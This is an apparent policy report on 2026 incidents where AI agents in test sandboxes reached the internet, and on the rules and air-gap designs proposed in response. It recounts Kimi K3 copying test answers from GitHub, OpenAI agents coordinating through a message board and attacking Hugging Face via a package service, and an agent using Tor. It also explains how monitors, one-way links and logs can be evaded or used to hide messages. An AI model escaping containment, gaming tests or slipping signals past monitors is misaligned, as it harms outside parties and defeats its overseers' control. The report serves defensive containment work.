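On August 7, the US security company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had broken out of a test. Frontier Security had run the test itself, using sandbox software that Britain's AISI gives away, according to Сизов (2026), *Китайський штучний інтелект Кімі пройшов кібертестування*, a Ukrainian-language account of Bloomberg's reporting. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) therefore overstated the incident when it described the model as having escaped a British government testing environment.

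Kimi K3's sandbox blocked most websites but allowed a short list for maintaining software packages, including GitHub. The answers to the test were publicly available there, and the model downloaded them without attacking anyone. *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports AISI's reply that the environment had been set up wrongly. Moonshot declined to comment.

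Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, presents the incident as a dispute over whether the model's guardrails or the sandbox was at fault. Both complaints could be fair. A model that looks up the answers has cheated, and because Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, anyone can run it in a poorly isolated sandbox. In terms of containment, though, the model used a connection that the sandbox permitted.

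### Defeated barriers and missing ones

A missing barrier is much easier to detect than a weak one. Before a test, someone can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, and if they succeed, the test should not start. Anthropic acknowledges that a careful check of this kind would have helped reveal the problem. It had stated in its instructions that the barrier existed, but nobody had checked.

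OpenAI's sandbox would have passed the same simple check, because it did block direct connections. To find its weakness, OpenAI would have had to attack the service behind it with something as capable as the models under test. Even then, OpenAI could not have been sure of finding every flaw before the agents did, which is the main argument for a second, independent barrier. Neither measure would have helped AISI, because its connection was not faulty. AISI needed to reconsider its decision to allow the connection.

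OpenAI, AISI and Frontier Security all opened their tests to the outside for a similar reason: agents need software. In each case the opening allowed more than its designers intended. Openings were also the weak point of the Livermore chamber. A developer looking for a sandbox's likely weak points could start by listing everything that has to pass in and out of it.

### How long it took to notice

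Unlike the leak at Livermore, which people nearby could hear and see, the AI incidents were silent, and some went unnoticed for months.

| Test | Barrier | First known event | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Defeated | First message between agents, May 12 | Connected to Hugging Face on July 20, after an alert the day before | 69 days |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Missing by mistake | January | Search of old records in August | About 7 months |
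| Anthropic, the other three incidents | Missing by mistake | April, for the earliest | Search of old records on July 24 | About 3 months |
| AISI | Left out on purpose | July 25 | Alert on July 28 | 3 days |

Some OpenAI employees had seen part of the problem several weeks before the 69 days ended. The alert came eight days after the breach of Hugging Face on July 11. Anthropic had no alert and might not have looked if OpenAI had said nothing.

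AISI was the fastest to notice and respond, stopping every run within an hour of the alert. Its security tools monitored traffic leaving its systems but weren't designed to supervise the test. The agent triggered them by sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

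## Official and company rules for isolating AI tests

The incidents of summer 2026 quickly led to new rules. OpenAI set new requirements for its own research in August, and three US agencies published a list of practices in October. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, followed in November. The three sets of rules share many measures for test teams, but almost none are compulsory, and the company running a test usually decides when to restart after something goes wrong.

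The broadest list is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. Their ten voluntary practices run from preparing for an incident to reporting it, and are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", now the US government's preferred term. Johnson (2026) describes the list in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* as the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes during AI tests.

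### Preparing the sandbox

The agencies want developers to assume, when designing their controls, that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. OpenAI acted on the opposite assumption in July, when it repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted its tests.

Much of the preparation consists of limiting the agent to the data, systems and tools that its task needs. Where possible, the agent should work on single-use machines, which the team creates for one run and then destroys, so that the next agent can't find anything it left behind. Single-use sandboxes alone would not have prevented the message board at OpenAI, because the agents left their notes on a service that all the sandboxes shared. The agencies therefore also advise restricting communication between agents to the channels the team intended.

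The guidance recommends a strict allowlist for network access, which blocks every connection not on the list. Permitted traffic should pass through a gateway where the team can monitor it in both directions. An allowlist can still permit too much. The one for Kimi K3's sandbox included GitHub, where the test's answers were. A team needs to know what each permitted site contains and what an agent could send to it, as well as whether its address looks reputable.

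OpenAI's August rules address the shared service more directly. They require network controls designed so that one compromised program or supporting service does not, by itself, let an agent reach the internet or another internal network. The package service had been such a weak point in July. OpenAI also requires stronger sandboxes for software that an agent could compromise through its output. For instance, a scoring program has to open whatever the agent submits, so a malicious submission could attack the scorer.

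The strictest version of these rules applies to Astra, models built for cyber work and all other cyber-related runs. OpenAI had only begun applying the rules when it announced them, and it kept many Astra runs paused until it could move them to compliant environments.

The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, is narrower than the American list. It covers tests of hacking ability and of agents meant for cyber defense, but not agents already in everyday use. It advises teams to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. Passwords and other credentials should be short-lived and easy to revoke, which makes them less useful to an agent that finds them later.

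The Australian agency also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The American agencies want clear instructions on what the agent may and may not do. Instructions made attacks much rarer when OpenAI tried them, so a team should use them, but the barrier still has to work when an agent ignores them. The instructions also have to be accurate, unlike Anthropic's, which described a barrier that did not exist.

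### An outer boundary

A capability evaluation often requires the team to weaken some of its own safeguards. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposes a layout that allows for this. Lu first distinguishes agents from ordinary software. A conventional program that fails a test normally stays the same until a developer changes it, but an agent that fails can make a new plan, write itself a tool, ask another agent for help or look for an unintended route within the same run.

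Lu would put the sandbox inside an outer boundary that the team enforces independently. The monitors, fixed controls and stored evidence sit between the two barriers, where the agents cannot alter them. A simulated company could sit there too, so that an agent that broke out of the sandbox would find a fake target and the team could watch what it did next without putting a real organization at risk. The team may let the agent continue, but must stop the run if the agent reaches an agreed limit, if the team can no longer monitor it adequately, or if anything threatens the outer boundary.

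This would have suited ExploitGym, because OpenAI could have kept its filters off inside the sandbox while the outer boundary remained at full strength.

The outer boundary is also software, so a model good enough to defeat one barrier may defeat another. Lu responds that checking a specific safety condition can be easier than solving the agent's task. For example, a network control can block the public internet without understanding the agent's plan. Lu accepts that some safety conditions are harder to check.

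The argument is sound for a boundary with no openings. But OpenAI's network controls also had a simple function, and the agents bypassed them through a service with a legitimate connection. An outer boundary with the same exception for software packages might have failed the same way. Lu's design requires that the two barriers share no such service, and Lu does not report any trial of the design.

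### Testing the barriers

The American agencies advise developers to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them, but to use AI only where an agent that strays beyond the exercise could not harm critical systems. Like Livermore's proof firings, such a test creates the danger the barrier is supposed to contain, and a model that can find a hole in the controls may go through it. The agencies list this problem among the areas for future work.

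By October, OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the boundaries around its training and evaluation environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The strongest models are the right attackers, because a test with a weaker one would not show whether a frontier model could do better. Using them also makes the first barrier test with each new model risky, because no earlier model is as capable.

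Lu suggests a simpler check that would have caught the missing barrier in Anthropic's tests. A team attempts a forbidden connection, and an independent verifier examines a separate recording of the network traffic, not the control's own report, to see whether the control blocked it. The verifier repeats the check whenever a change to the environment might affect the control. The equivalent at Hertfordshire would have been a sensor that monitored airflow instead of the fan's power supply.

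### Watching the run

OpenAI's August rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Once the company decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. The monitoring has several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

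OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under these rules, up to an hour could pass before anyone stopped the agent, whereas an automatic limit on a rocket stand works in a fraction of a second. Agents working at the average pace of the attack on Hugging Face would take a few hundred actions in that hour.

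Within weeks of announcing the rule, OpenAI took longer than an hour to stop a run. On September 20, an agent in a training run reached the internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Detection was quick enough, and the delay came from deciding what to do, as it had in June.

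OpenAI has since relied less on people to make that decision. Under guidelines it published on September 28, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. That alone would not have helped on September 20, when someone was looking at the problem almost immediately. A rule OpenAI described in November would have helped, because it stops a run automatically when the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

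Lu adds that the monitors should send their findings only to people or authorized controls, never to the agent. An agent that saw the findings could work out what the monitors were looking for. Lu also recommends having several supervisors, human or AI, separately judge any action that could have serious consequences before it goes ahead. This takes time and computing power, so the team should decide beforehand which actions need it.

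Using both people and AI systems to monitor tests would be a change for the industry. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because people cannot read so much data. An AI monitor may make the same mistake as the model it monitors. Anthropic's monitors did so when they accepted Mythos 5's conclusion that a real company was simulated.

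### Stopping work that the agent has started

Stopping a model may not stop everything it has started. Lu describes an agent that has passed part of its task to another agent, scheduled an action for later and launched a program that runs on its own. It may also have left saved instructions or changed settings that affect other agents after the run ends.

Shutting the agent down can even trigger a task, for example if a program is set to start one when the agent's regular signal stops. The team would have to disable that task before stopping the agent. Lu therefore proposes "coordinated shutdown". During the run, the test environment records all the work that each agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions used for it. When the team needs to stop the run, a shutdown controller uses those records to cancel current and future tasks and revoke access. The agents must not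 be able to edit the records.

Coordinated shutdown cannot stop a program on another organization's computer or recall data that has already left. Lu sees this as another reason to focus on the outer boundary.

OpenAI has built a faster way to stop the models themselves. Its *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into the program. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from the way the system stores permissions and that OpenAI is working to eliminate it.

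Control Room is more like an engine's shutoff valve than the control room at a firing site, which protects the operators. It also stops the models if it goes down itself. But a program that an agent has already launched may keep running without further output from the model. To stop that program too, OpenAI would need records of the kind Lu describes.

The Australian agency advises teams to test their emergency shutdown and make sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test when necessary. The American agencies recommend drills that also cover detection, recovery and reporting. A drill might have shown OpenAI before September that its staff could take two hours to decide whether to stop a run.

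### Near misses and restarts

The American agencies define a control incident as one in which agents, without being told to, take significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not any outsider is affected. By that definition, OpenAI probably had an incident in May, when its agents started using the message board.

A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. An example would be a test machine accidentally connected to the internet, where no agent used the connection. The agencies want developers to have criteria and severity scores for both near misses and incidents, and to be able to block an agent quickly after either. If developers also share their findings, they can gather evidence without waiting for accidents.

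Developers should also give outsiders a way to report incidents. This will help only victims who know whose agent attacked them, and Hugging Face did not know. The practices for developers' own incident reports are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

Developers should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI did this more thoroughly after the Hugging Face incident than before its restart in early July. It halted research runs that let frontier models run code or use tools that might reach the internet, restored a more limited way to run code, and then reviewed the remaining work case by case. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

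The agencies want a developer's executives to hear about the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a run. In June, on-call staff had advised continuing OpenAI's run.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's September guidelines would give individual reviewers more power. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the training team would write a safety case covering the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. Another person would look for flaws in the case and write a dissent report, and the team would have to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then examine the case, and any one of them could veto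 the run.

A veto is a real safeguard because one doubtful reviewer is enough to keep a run stopped. The procedure would also apply to runs already under way, and the company would prepare a plan for pausing all affected training if a new flaw undermined the safety case. The guidelines have been presented as a formal red line, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as initial and treats full safety cases as a goal.

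The reviewers would all be senior people at OpenAI, which wants the run finished. OpenAI hopes to offset this by making each run's leader accountable for its safety case in performance reviews. No one outside the company has to approve a restart, whereas the US military's explosives sites need approval from a board that does not carry out their tests.

### What the precautions cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers (running a model, rather than adjusting its weights), though the figure varies a lot between runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors, so the total added computing is unknown.

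OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", on top of the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Forlini reports that the company's framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, so the pause was not entirely voluntary.

Anthropic has accepted a longer delay, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it. On November 30 he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued.

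Six weeks is a substantial delay for a company whose competitors are still training, so it is good evidence that a leading developer will give up time to prepare. It is weaker evidence of how much delay isolation would cause, because a model has no tools during pretraining and there is little to contain. The work was presumably meant to protect the weights and prepare for the later stages. Amodei also did not separate the time spent on security from the time spent on alignment.

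### What the law requires

The American practices are voluntary, and the Australian document is advice. OpenAI's requirements are company policy, so they bind its staff, but the company can change them. Some laws apply to frontier developers, but these mostly regulate what developers publish and report, and let developers choose how to isolate a test.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's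 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so an isolation rule could become binding there if the company included it in that framework. OpenAI announced its August requirements in a blog post and said it would add them to its Preparedness Framework later. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to models covered by the European Union's AI Act and notes that the company's internal practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires.

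Outside checks are increasing, though most are voluntary. The American agencies recommend independent auditors. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR and three other organizations would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Johnson reports that critics think developers rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups and should use established cybersecurity firms.

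The next US standards may give auditors something more definite to check. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If these cover isolation, an auditor could ask to see, for example, the record of a blocked connection or how long the last shutdown drill took. The standards will still rest on voluntary commitments the companies made to the White House in September.

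Some developers are asking for more than that. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October, calls on governments to require model developers to secure the systems they control. Amodei's November plan would go further by letting the government block risky training.

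## Training and testing on computers cut off from the internet

Most of the 2026 rules let a developer keep its test machines connected and are meant to control what passes through the connection. An air gap is stricter because the system has no network connection to the outside world. A site with an air gap is the closest AI counterpart to a purpose-built test cell. The nearest existing example is at Los Alamos, where a commercial AI model runs on a classified network, but this falls far short of training a frontier model in isolation.

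### A finished model at Los Alamos

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Livermore and Sandia to share. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Its uses include studying how plutonium ages.

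In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Demand from the laboratory's staff was immediately overwhelming.

The delivery shows that a developer can carry a model into a closed network and that people there will find it useful, but not that anyone can train a frontier model there. OpenAI had already trained o3 elsewhere, and running a finished model takes far less computing and far fewer outside supplies than training one. Unlike a test cell, the network was meant to keep Los Alamos's secrets from outsiders, and nobody was using it to find out whether o3 would try to get out.

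### RAND's five security levels

Proposals for isolated AI sites mostly start from the scale that RAND (2024) published in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviews with more than 30 experts. Level 1 stops only amateurs. The higher levels are cumulative:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good standard security, with the weights on a limited number of monitored systems |
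| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

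At level 5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. They would also add noise and delays to the computers' activity so that a spy could not learn anything from its timing or electrical signals. RAND judged that no company could reach this level in 2024. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the report suggested that the measures might take five years to put in place.

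The levels are based on expert judgment, unlike the distances in the explosives rules, which come from measured blasts. RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

In 2024, Belfield judged that no company had reached level 3, and companies have improved since then. In a 2025 conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and noted that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the companies at roughly level 3. Anthropic had adopted parts of level 4, including a limit on outgoing data, although it enforced the limit in the network and not in hardware. The essay also reports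 that in April 2026, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day of the model's limited release.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed design for level 5. It is a first draft that security staff from several AI companies helped to shape. The design assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend. The company's whole development network has an air gap. Inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" contain every system that handles the weights directly, and each enclave has to fit in one facility. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and transfers too large for that limit have to go out on encrypted drives. The aim is that by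 2028 or 2029, companies will be able to switch to this level within six months of deciding to.

### Keeping a thief out or a model in

Many of these measures have little to do with containing a model:

| Measure | Effect on a thief | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Has to get inside or recruit someone who can | Cannot reach outside systems over a network |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Cannot copy the weights in a useful time | Cannot send out its weights, but can still send short messages |
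| Guards, background checks and two-person access | Much less likely to get in | Little, though it would have to persuade two people to help it |
| Encrypted memory in the AI chips | Cannot read the weights from a hacked computer | None, because the model runs as usual |
| Signed software only | Cannot plant a program | Cannot run its own programs next to the weights |
| Confined machines for code that models write | Little | Has to break out of them before it can attack anything else |
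| Shielded equipment racks | Cannot eavesdrop on electrical emissions | Cannot use those emissions to send a signal |

The shielding is mainly meant to stop spies, but Thiergart and colleagues also consider that an advanced model might send signals through a computer's emissions. They expect defenses against states to overlap substantially with defenses against a model that tries to escape, and they leave measures specific to such models for later versions.

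Containing a model is therefore much cheaper than reaching level 5. Running OpenAI's agents on disconnected machines in an ordinary locked room would have kept them from reaching Hugging Face, but it would also have put another copy of the weights in that room. RAND warns that less secure copies can undo thorough protection elsewhere, so a developer that sets up a separate test site has to guard it about as well as the main one.

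An air gap around the weights also does not protect a company's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can share some technical insights in a brief conversation or read them off a screen.

### What a large run needs from outside

A developer that disconnects a run from the internet has to copy what the run needs from it into the site, simulate it or manage without it. Some needs are much easier to meet than others.

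| Need | Copy it inside | Simulate it | Do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Works well for stored text, after a delay for screening | A model can write practice material, but may repeat its own mistakes | Not possible |
| Software packages | Works well, though the copies go out of date | Rarely useful, because programs need the real package | Limits agents to basic tools |
| Web search | Saved pages with a local search engine | Invented websites, which agents may recognize as fake | Suits tasks that need no research |
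| User feedback | Old ratings, which are of earlier models' answers | A second model plays the user | Employees rate a much smaller number of answers |
| Repairs | Spare parts and diagnostic tools on site | Not possible | Broken machines stay off and the run slows down |
| Staff | Work at the site or in secure offices linked to it | AI agents do some of the research | Fewer people, so problems take longer to solve |

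**Training data** is the simplest to handle, because the developer can collect it months ahead. Thiergart and colleagues would keep all incoming data in a physically separate staging area while software checks it for material meant to sabotage a model. People would review what the software flags. They acknowledge that the best available checks would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

Software packages matter most for containment because several of the 2026 sandboxes had openings to let them in. A complete library of packages inside the site makes those openings unnecessary. New versions have to wait for the next delivery, but this hardly matters in a test that uses fixed versions. Someone still has to check what is in the library, because the answers that Kimi K3 found on GitHub could also have been in a local copy.

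Isolation limits web search more. A saved collection of pages gives every agent the same results, which makes runs easier to compare, but it contains no recent news, and an agent can't log in or place an order. Engineers can build imitation shops and mail servers for these tasks, but each one takes work, and an agent trained on them may learn habits that fail on real websites.

**User feedback** also becomes less realistic when a model plays the user, because real people are vague and change their minds, and the model is likely to be more predictable. The developer could regularly copy in ratings from its public products, but those ratings would always be for earlier models than the one in training.

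Isolation mainly slows repairs. Under the draft standard, a chip maker's technician would need a constant escort with the highest internal clearance, and the site would log everything the technician did. The chip maker could not diagnose faults remotely, so the site would need its own experts and a good stock of parts.

Staff may be the hardest to replace. Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would move to a data center in the desert, and considers government clearance too slow for an industry that employs so many foreign citizens. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who expected engineers to join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota. In the same article, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, replies that level 5 would affect only the small groups who work directly with the weights.

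The draft standard partly supports Nevo's reply. It lets offices in places like San Francisco join the isolated network through encrypted links, while the weights stay in the data center. But those offices would need the same physical protection, with no phones or wireless devices and generally no windows. The standard also bans interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, so a researcher there would have to send a new program through testing and signing even to change one line. Work elsewhere on the isolated network could go faster.

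In May 2026, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October 19, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, though without matching physical security, and was running work in them to see how much productivity it would lose. It plans to run models in isolated environments soon, which would be closer to what Los Alamos does than to training.

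### Pretraining is easy to disconnect but hard to house

Pretraining needs no live services, so it loses little behind an air gap, but the size of the site it requires is a difficulty. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that can run models but not pretrain them. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as at the national laboratories.

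A company that spreads one training run over several data centers has to exchange weight updates between them constantly, and the draft standard's limit on outgoing data might make that impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that separate sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange updates on physical drives once a day. They leave open whether any long-distance link can be secured against the most capable states.

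*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies cannot reach level 5 without the government, because they lack its secure locations and its ability to catch foreign spies. Companies also have a weak incentive to pay for level 5, since much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Both arguments are convincing when the goal is to prevent theft, but they are a poor reason to delay containment. Pretraining also needs containment less than any other stage does.

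### Reinforcement learning and the need for live services

The most serious objection to air gaps concerns reinforcement learning. If a developer wants a model to search the web, respond to users and call other companies' software, the model has to practice those things in training. A model that practiced only on saved pages and imitation services would be worse at using the real ones.

The objection holds for some training, but a lot of agent training consists of writing code, solving mathematics problems and using ordinary programs, all of which a developer could supply locally. The usual reply is that only the riskiest work needs to be isolated. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a similar approach to security in general, in which companies would start with internal models that pose more risk than their public ones, such as models without safeguards or with extra training in hacking.

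Developers may not know in advance which runs are risky. The message board at OpenAI started during a training run, and Scaled Composites had considered its flow test safe. It would be better to make offline training the default for agents that use tools, and to require a specific reason for each live service. The developer could leave practice with live services until late in training, after testing the model offline, and allow only the services that the practice needs. This would shorten the exposure but not eliminate the risk, because the model would be at its most capable when it went online.

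The draft standard's layout suits this kind of training fairly well. The model runs inside a weight enclave, and the code it writes runs on confined machines elsewhere in the isolated network. An agent that broke out of its machine would still be behind the air gap, which is much harder to cross than the software boundary Lu proposes. To reduce outgoing data, however, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. This could weaken monitoring, because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning. A developer using monitors like these would have to put them inside the enclave too.

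### Evaluations are the best candidates

A capability evaluation is the easiest of the three to isolate because it doesn't adjust the weights, usually needs far fewer computers than training, and may last only days. An air gap would also have made the instructions given to the models in Anthropic's tests true.

Tests without internet access are less realistic, which is why AISI allowed it. An agent that can't look up a new technique may score too low, and a developer that trusts the score may release the model with weak safeguards. Testers can reduce this error by loading the tools and documents that an attacker would probably look for onto the test computers. They can also run the offline test first. If the model does dangerous things even without the internet, they may have learned enough to choose strong safeguards without running the online test.

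### Links that carry data one way

An isolated site still needs to receive data, and people outside may want to monitor it. A one-way link, or data diode, can help with both. In a common design, an optical fiber has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Software at the receiving end can't send anything back through the link because that end has no transmitter. The NIST security controls that Thiergart and colleagues build on list one-way hardware as one way to control the flow of information.

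A link that only carries data inward could deliver training data and software updates without giving an agent a way out. The sender gets no confirmation that a file has arrived intact, so it has to send extra data for correcting errors. Live web search won't work, because a search has to send a query out. The link also doesn't stop harmful files from coming in, so the staging area is still necessary. It is also necessary for files that people carry in on removable drives. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, got into isolated computers that way.

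An outward-only link could send monitoring records to people elsewhere, who could watch the run but not interfere with it. This would help an outside auditor, or a company that wants a copy of its records where no agent can alter them. But an agent that can influence the records can hide a message in them. Limiting the volume of records would stop the weights from leaking out, but not a short, dangerous piece of text.

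Using both links together can recreate the connection that the air gap was meant to remove. If a program outside reads the monitoring records and automatically sends in any missing software package, an agent could request things from the internet by causing the right errors, much as OpenAI's agents used their package service, though more slowly. To prevent this, the site could take deliveries on a fixed schedule or have a person choose what goes in.

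### When the weights have to leave

A developer that wants to sell access to a model eventually has to put it on computers that customers can reach. It could move the weights off the site on guarded drives, as was done to bring o3's weights to Los Alamos, but they would then be on a system connected to the internet. RAND's level 5 exempts this kind of production use from isolation. RAND recommends developing special hardware that would hold the weights and let only the model's answers out.

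Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. Researchers had already recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Thiergart's open questions include whether a company could keep running models at level 5 at all. If a developer publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, it no longer has a reason to protect its own copies from theft.

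Isolation is therefore most useful before release, and for models that a company never releases, which may become more common. The draft standard is mainly for a company whose models do much of its AI research, and which earns more from that research than from selling access to its models. Such a company could keep its strongest model for internal use and sell access to a weaker one.

Containment also ends when the model leaves the isolated computers. A developer can't clean a model's weights the way the Livermore crew cleans its chamber, because any bad behavior that training reinforced is part of the weights. The developer has to look for that behavior while the model is still isolated, though some of it may appear only when the model has real services to use.

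Nevo would also use the pilot sites as emergency storage for models found after training to need the highest security. That would work only if the developer could find every other copy, and in July OpenAI at first missed a copy.

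## How an information hazard differs from a blast

OpenAI could overlook a copy of its research model because copying weights leaves the original unchanged. An explosives team never has to search for a second copy of a charge it has already fired. This is one of several differences between a charge and an AI model:

| Property | Explosive charge | AI model or its output |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of distance | Blast weakens as it travels | A copy works equally well anywhere |
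| Upper limit on the effect | Set by the explosive and anything else that can burn | Unknown until somebody tests the model |
| What remains afterward | Debris | The weights and the records of the run |
| Behavior at a barrier | Pressure and fragments act on whatever they reach | An agent can try one route after another |
| Detection | Immediate | Can take months |
| Test result | Usually harmless to read | May contain a usable method of attack |
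| Repeating the test | Needs a new test article | Can restart from a saved point |

### Distance and copies

The quantity-distance rules work because a blast weakens as it spreads, so it does less harm to people farther away. Stolen model weights, however, run equally well anywhere, and copying does not degrade them. Distance does not make an agent's commands less effective either, so Hugging Face would have been no safer if its servers had been farther from OpenAI's.

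The risk from leaked information depends mainly on who has it and what else they need to use it. The risk can also fall with time. A method of breaking into a program loses most of its value once people repair the flaw, so delaying a leak by a few months may prevent much of the harm.

### An unknown upper limit

A charge cannot release more energy than its chemistry allows. Livermore's designers treated a full working charge as 78 kg of TNT, or about 326 megajoules at the conventional 4.184 megajoules per kilogram. The 2021 leak showed that the laboratory also had to count everything else in the chamber that could burn. That total is limited too, because a fire can use only the fuel and air available.

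Nobody can calculate such a limit for a model. The computing power used in training is a rough guide to a model's abilities, but the same weights can do more with better tools, more time to reason or other agents to work with, so the developer has to find out what the model can do by testing it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016), published ten years before the Hugging Face incident, points out that a test of whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of thinking. It concludes that an AGI's container must hold even if the system turns out to be far more intelligent than its builders expected.

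Explosives engineers face a milder version of this problem with methane rockets, so they start with small tests. An AI developer can likewise test a smaller or partly trained model first, but has no equivalent of the cube-root rule for scaling up the result.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were studying hard-to-detect data leaks long before there were AI models to contain. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program written by someone else. Lampson called the problem of keeping the program from passing that data to its owner, while still letting it do its job, the confinement problem. The customer can detect a program that does its job badly from its wrong answers, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

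An explosion is hard to miss, but OpenAI took 69 days to connect its agents' first messages with the attack on Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner.

Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a program could leak:

- **Storage** is anything the program can write and its owner can later read, such as a temporary file.
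- **Legitimate channels** exist for another purpose. For example, the program could hide a number in the exact amount of its bill.
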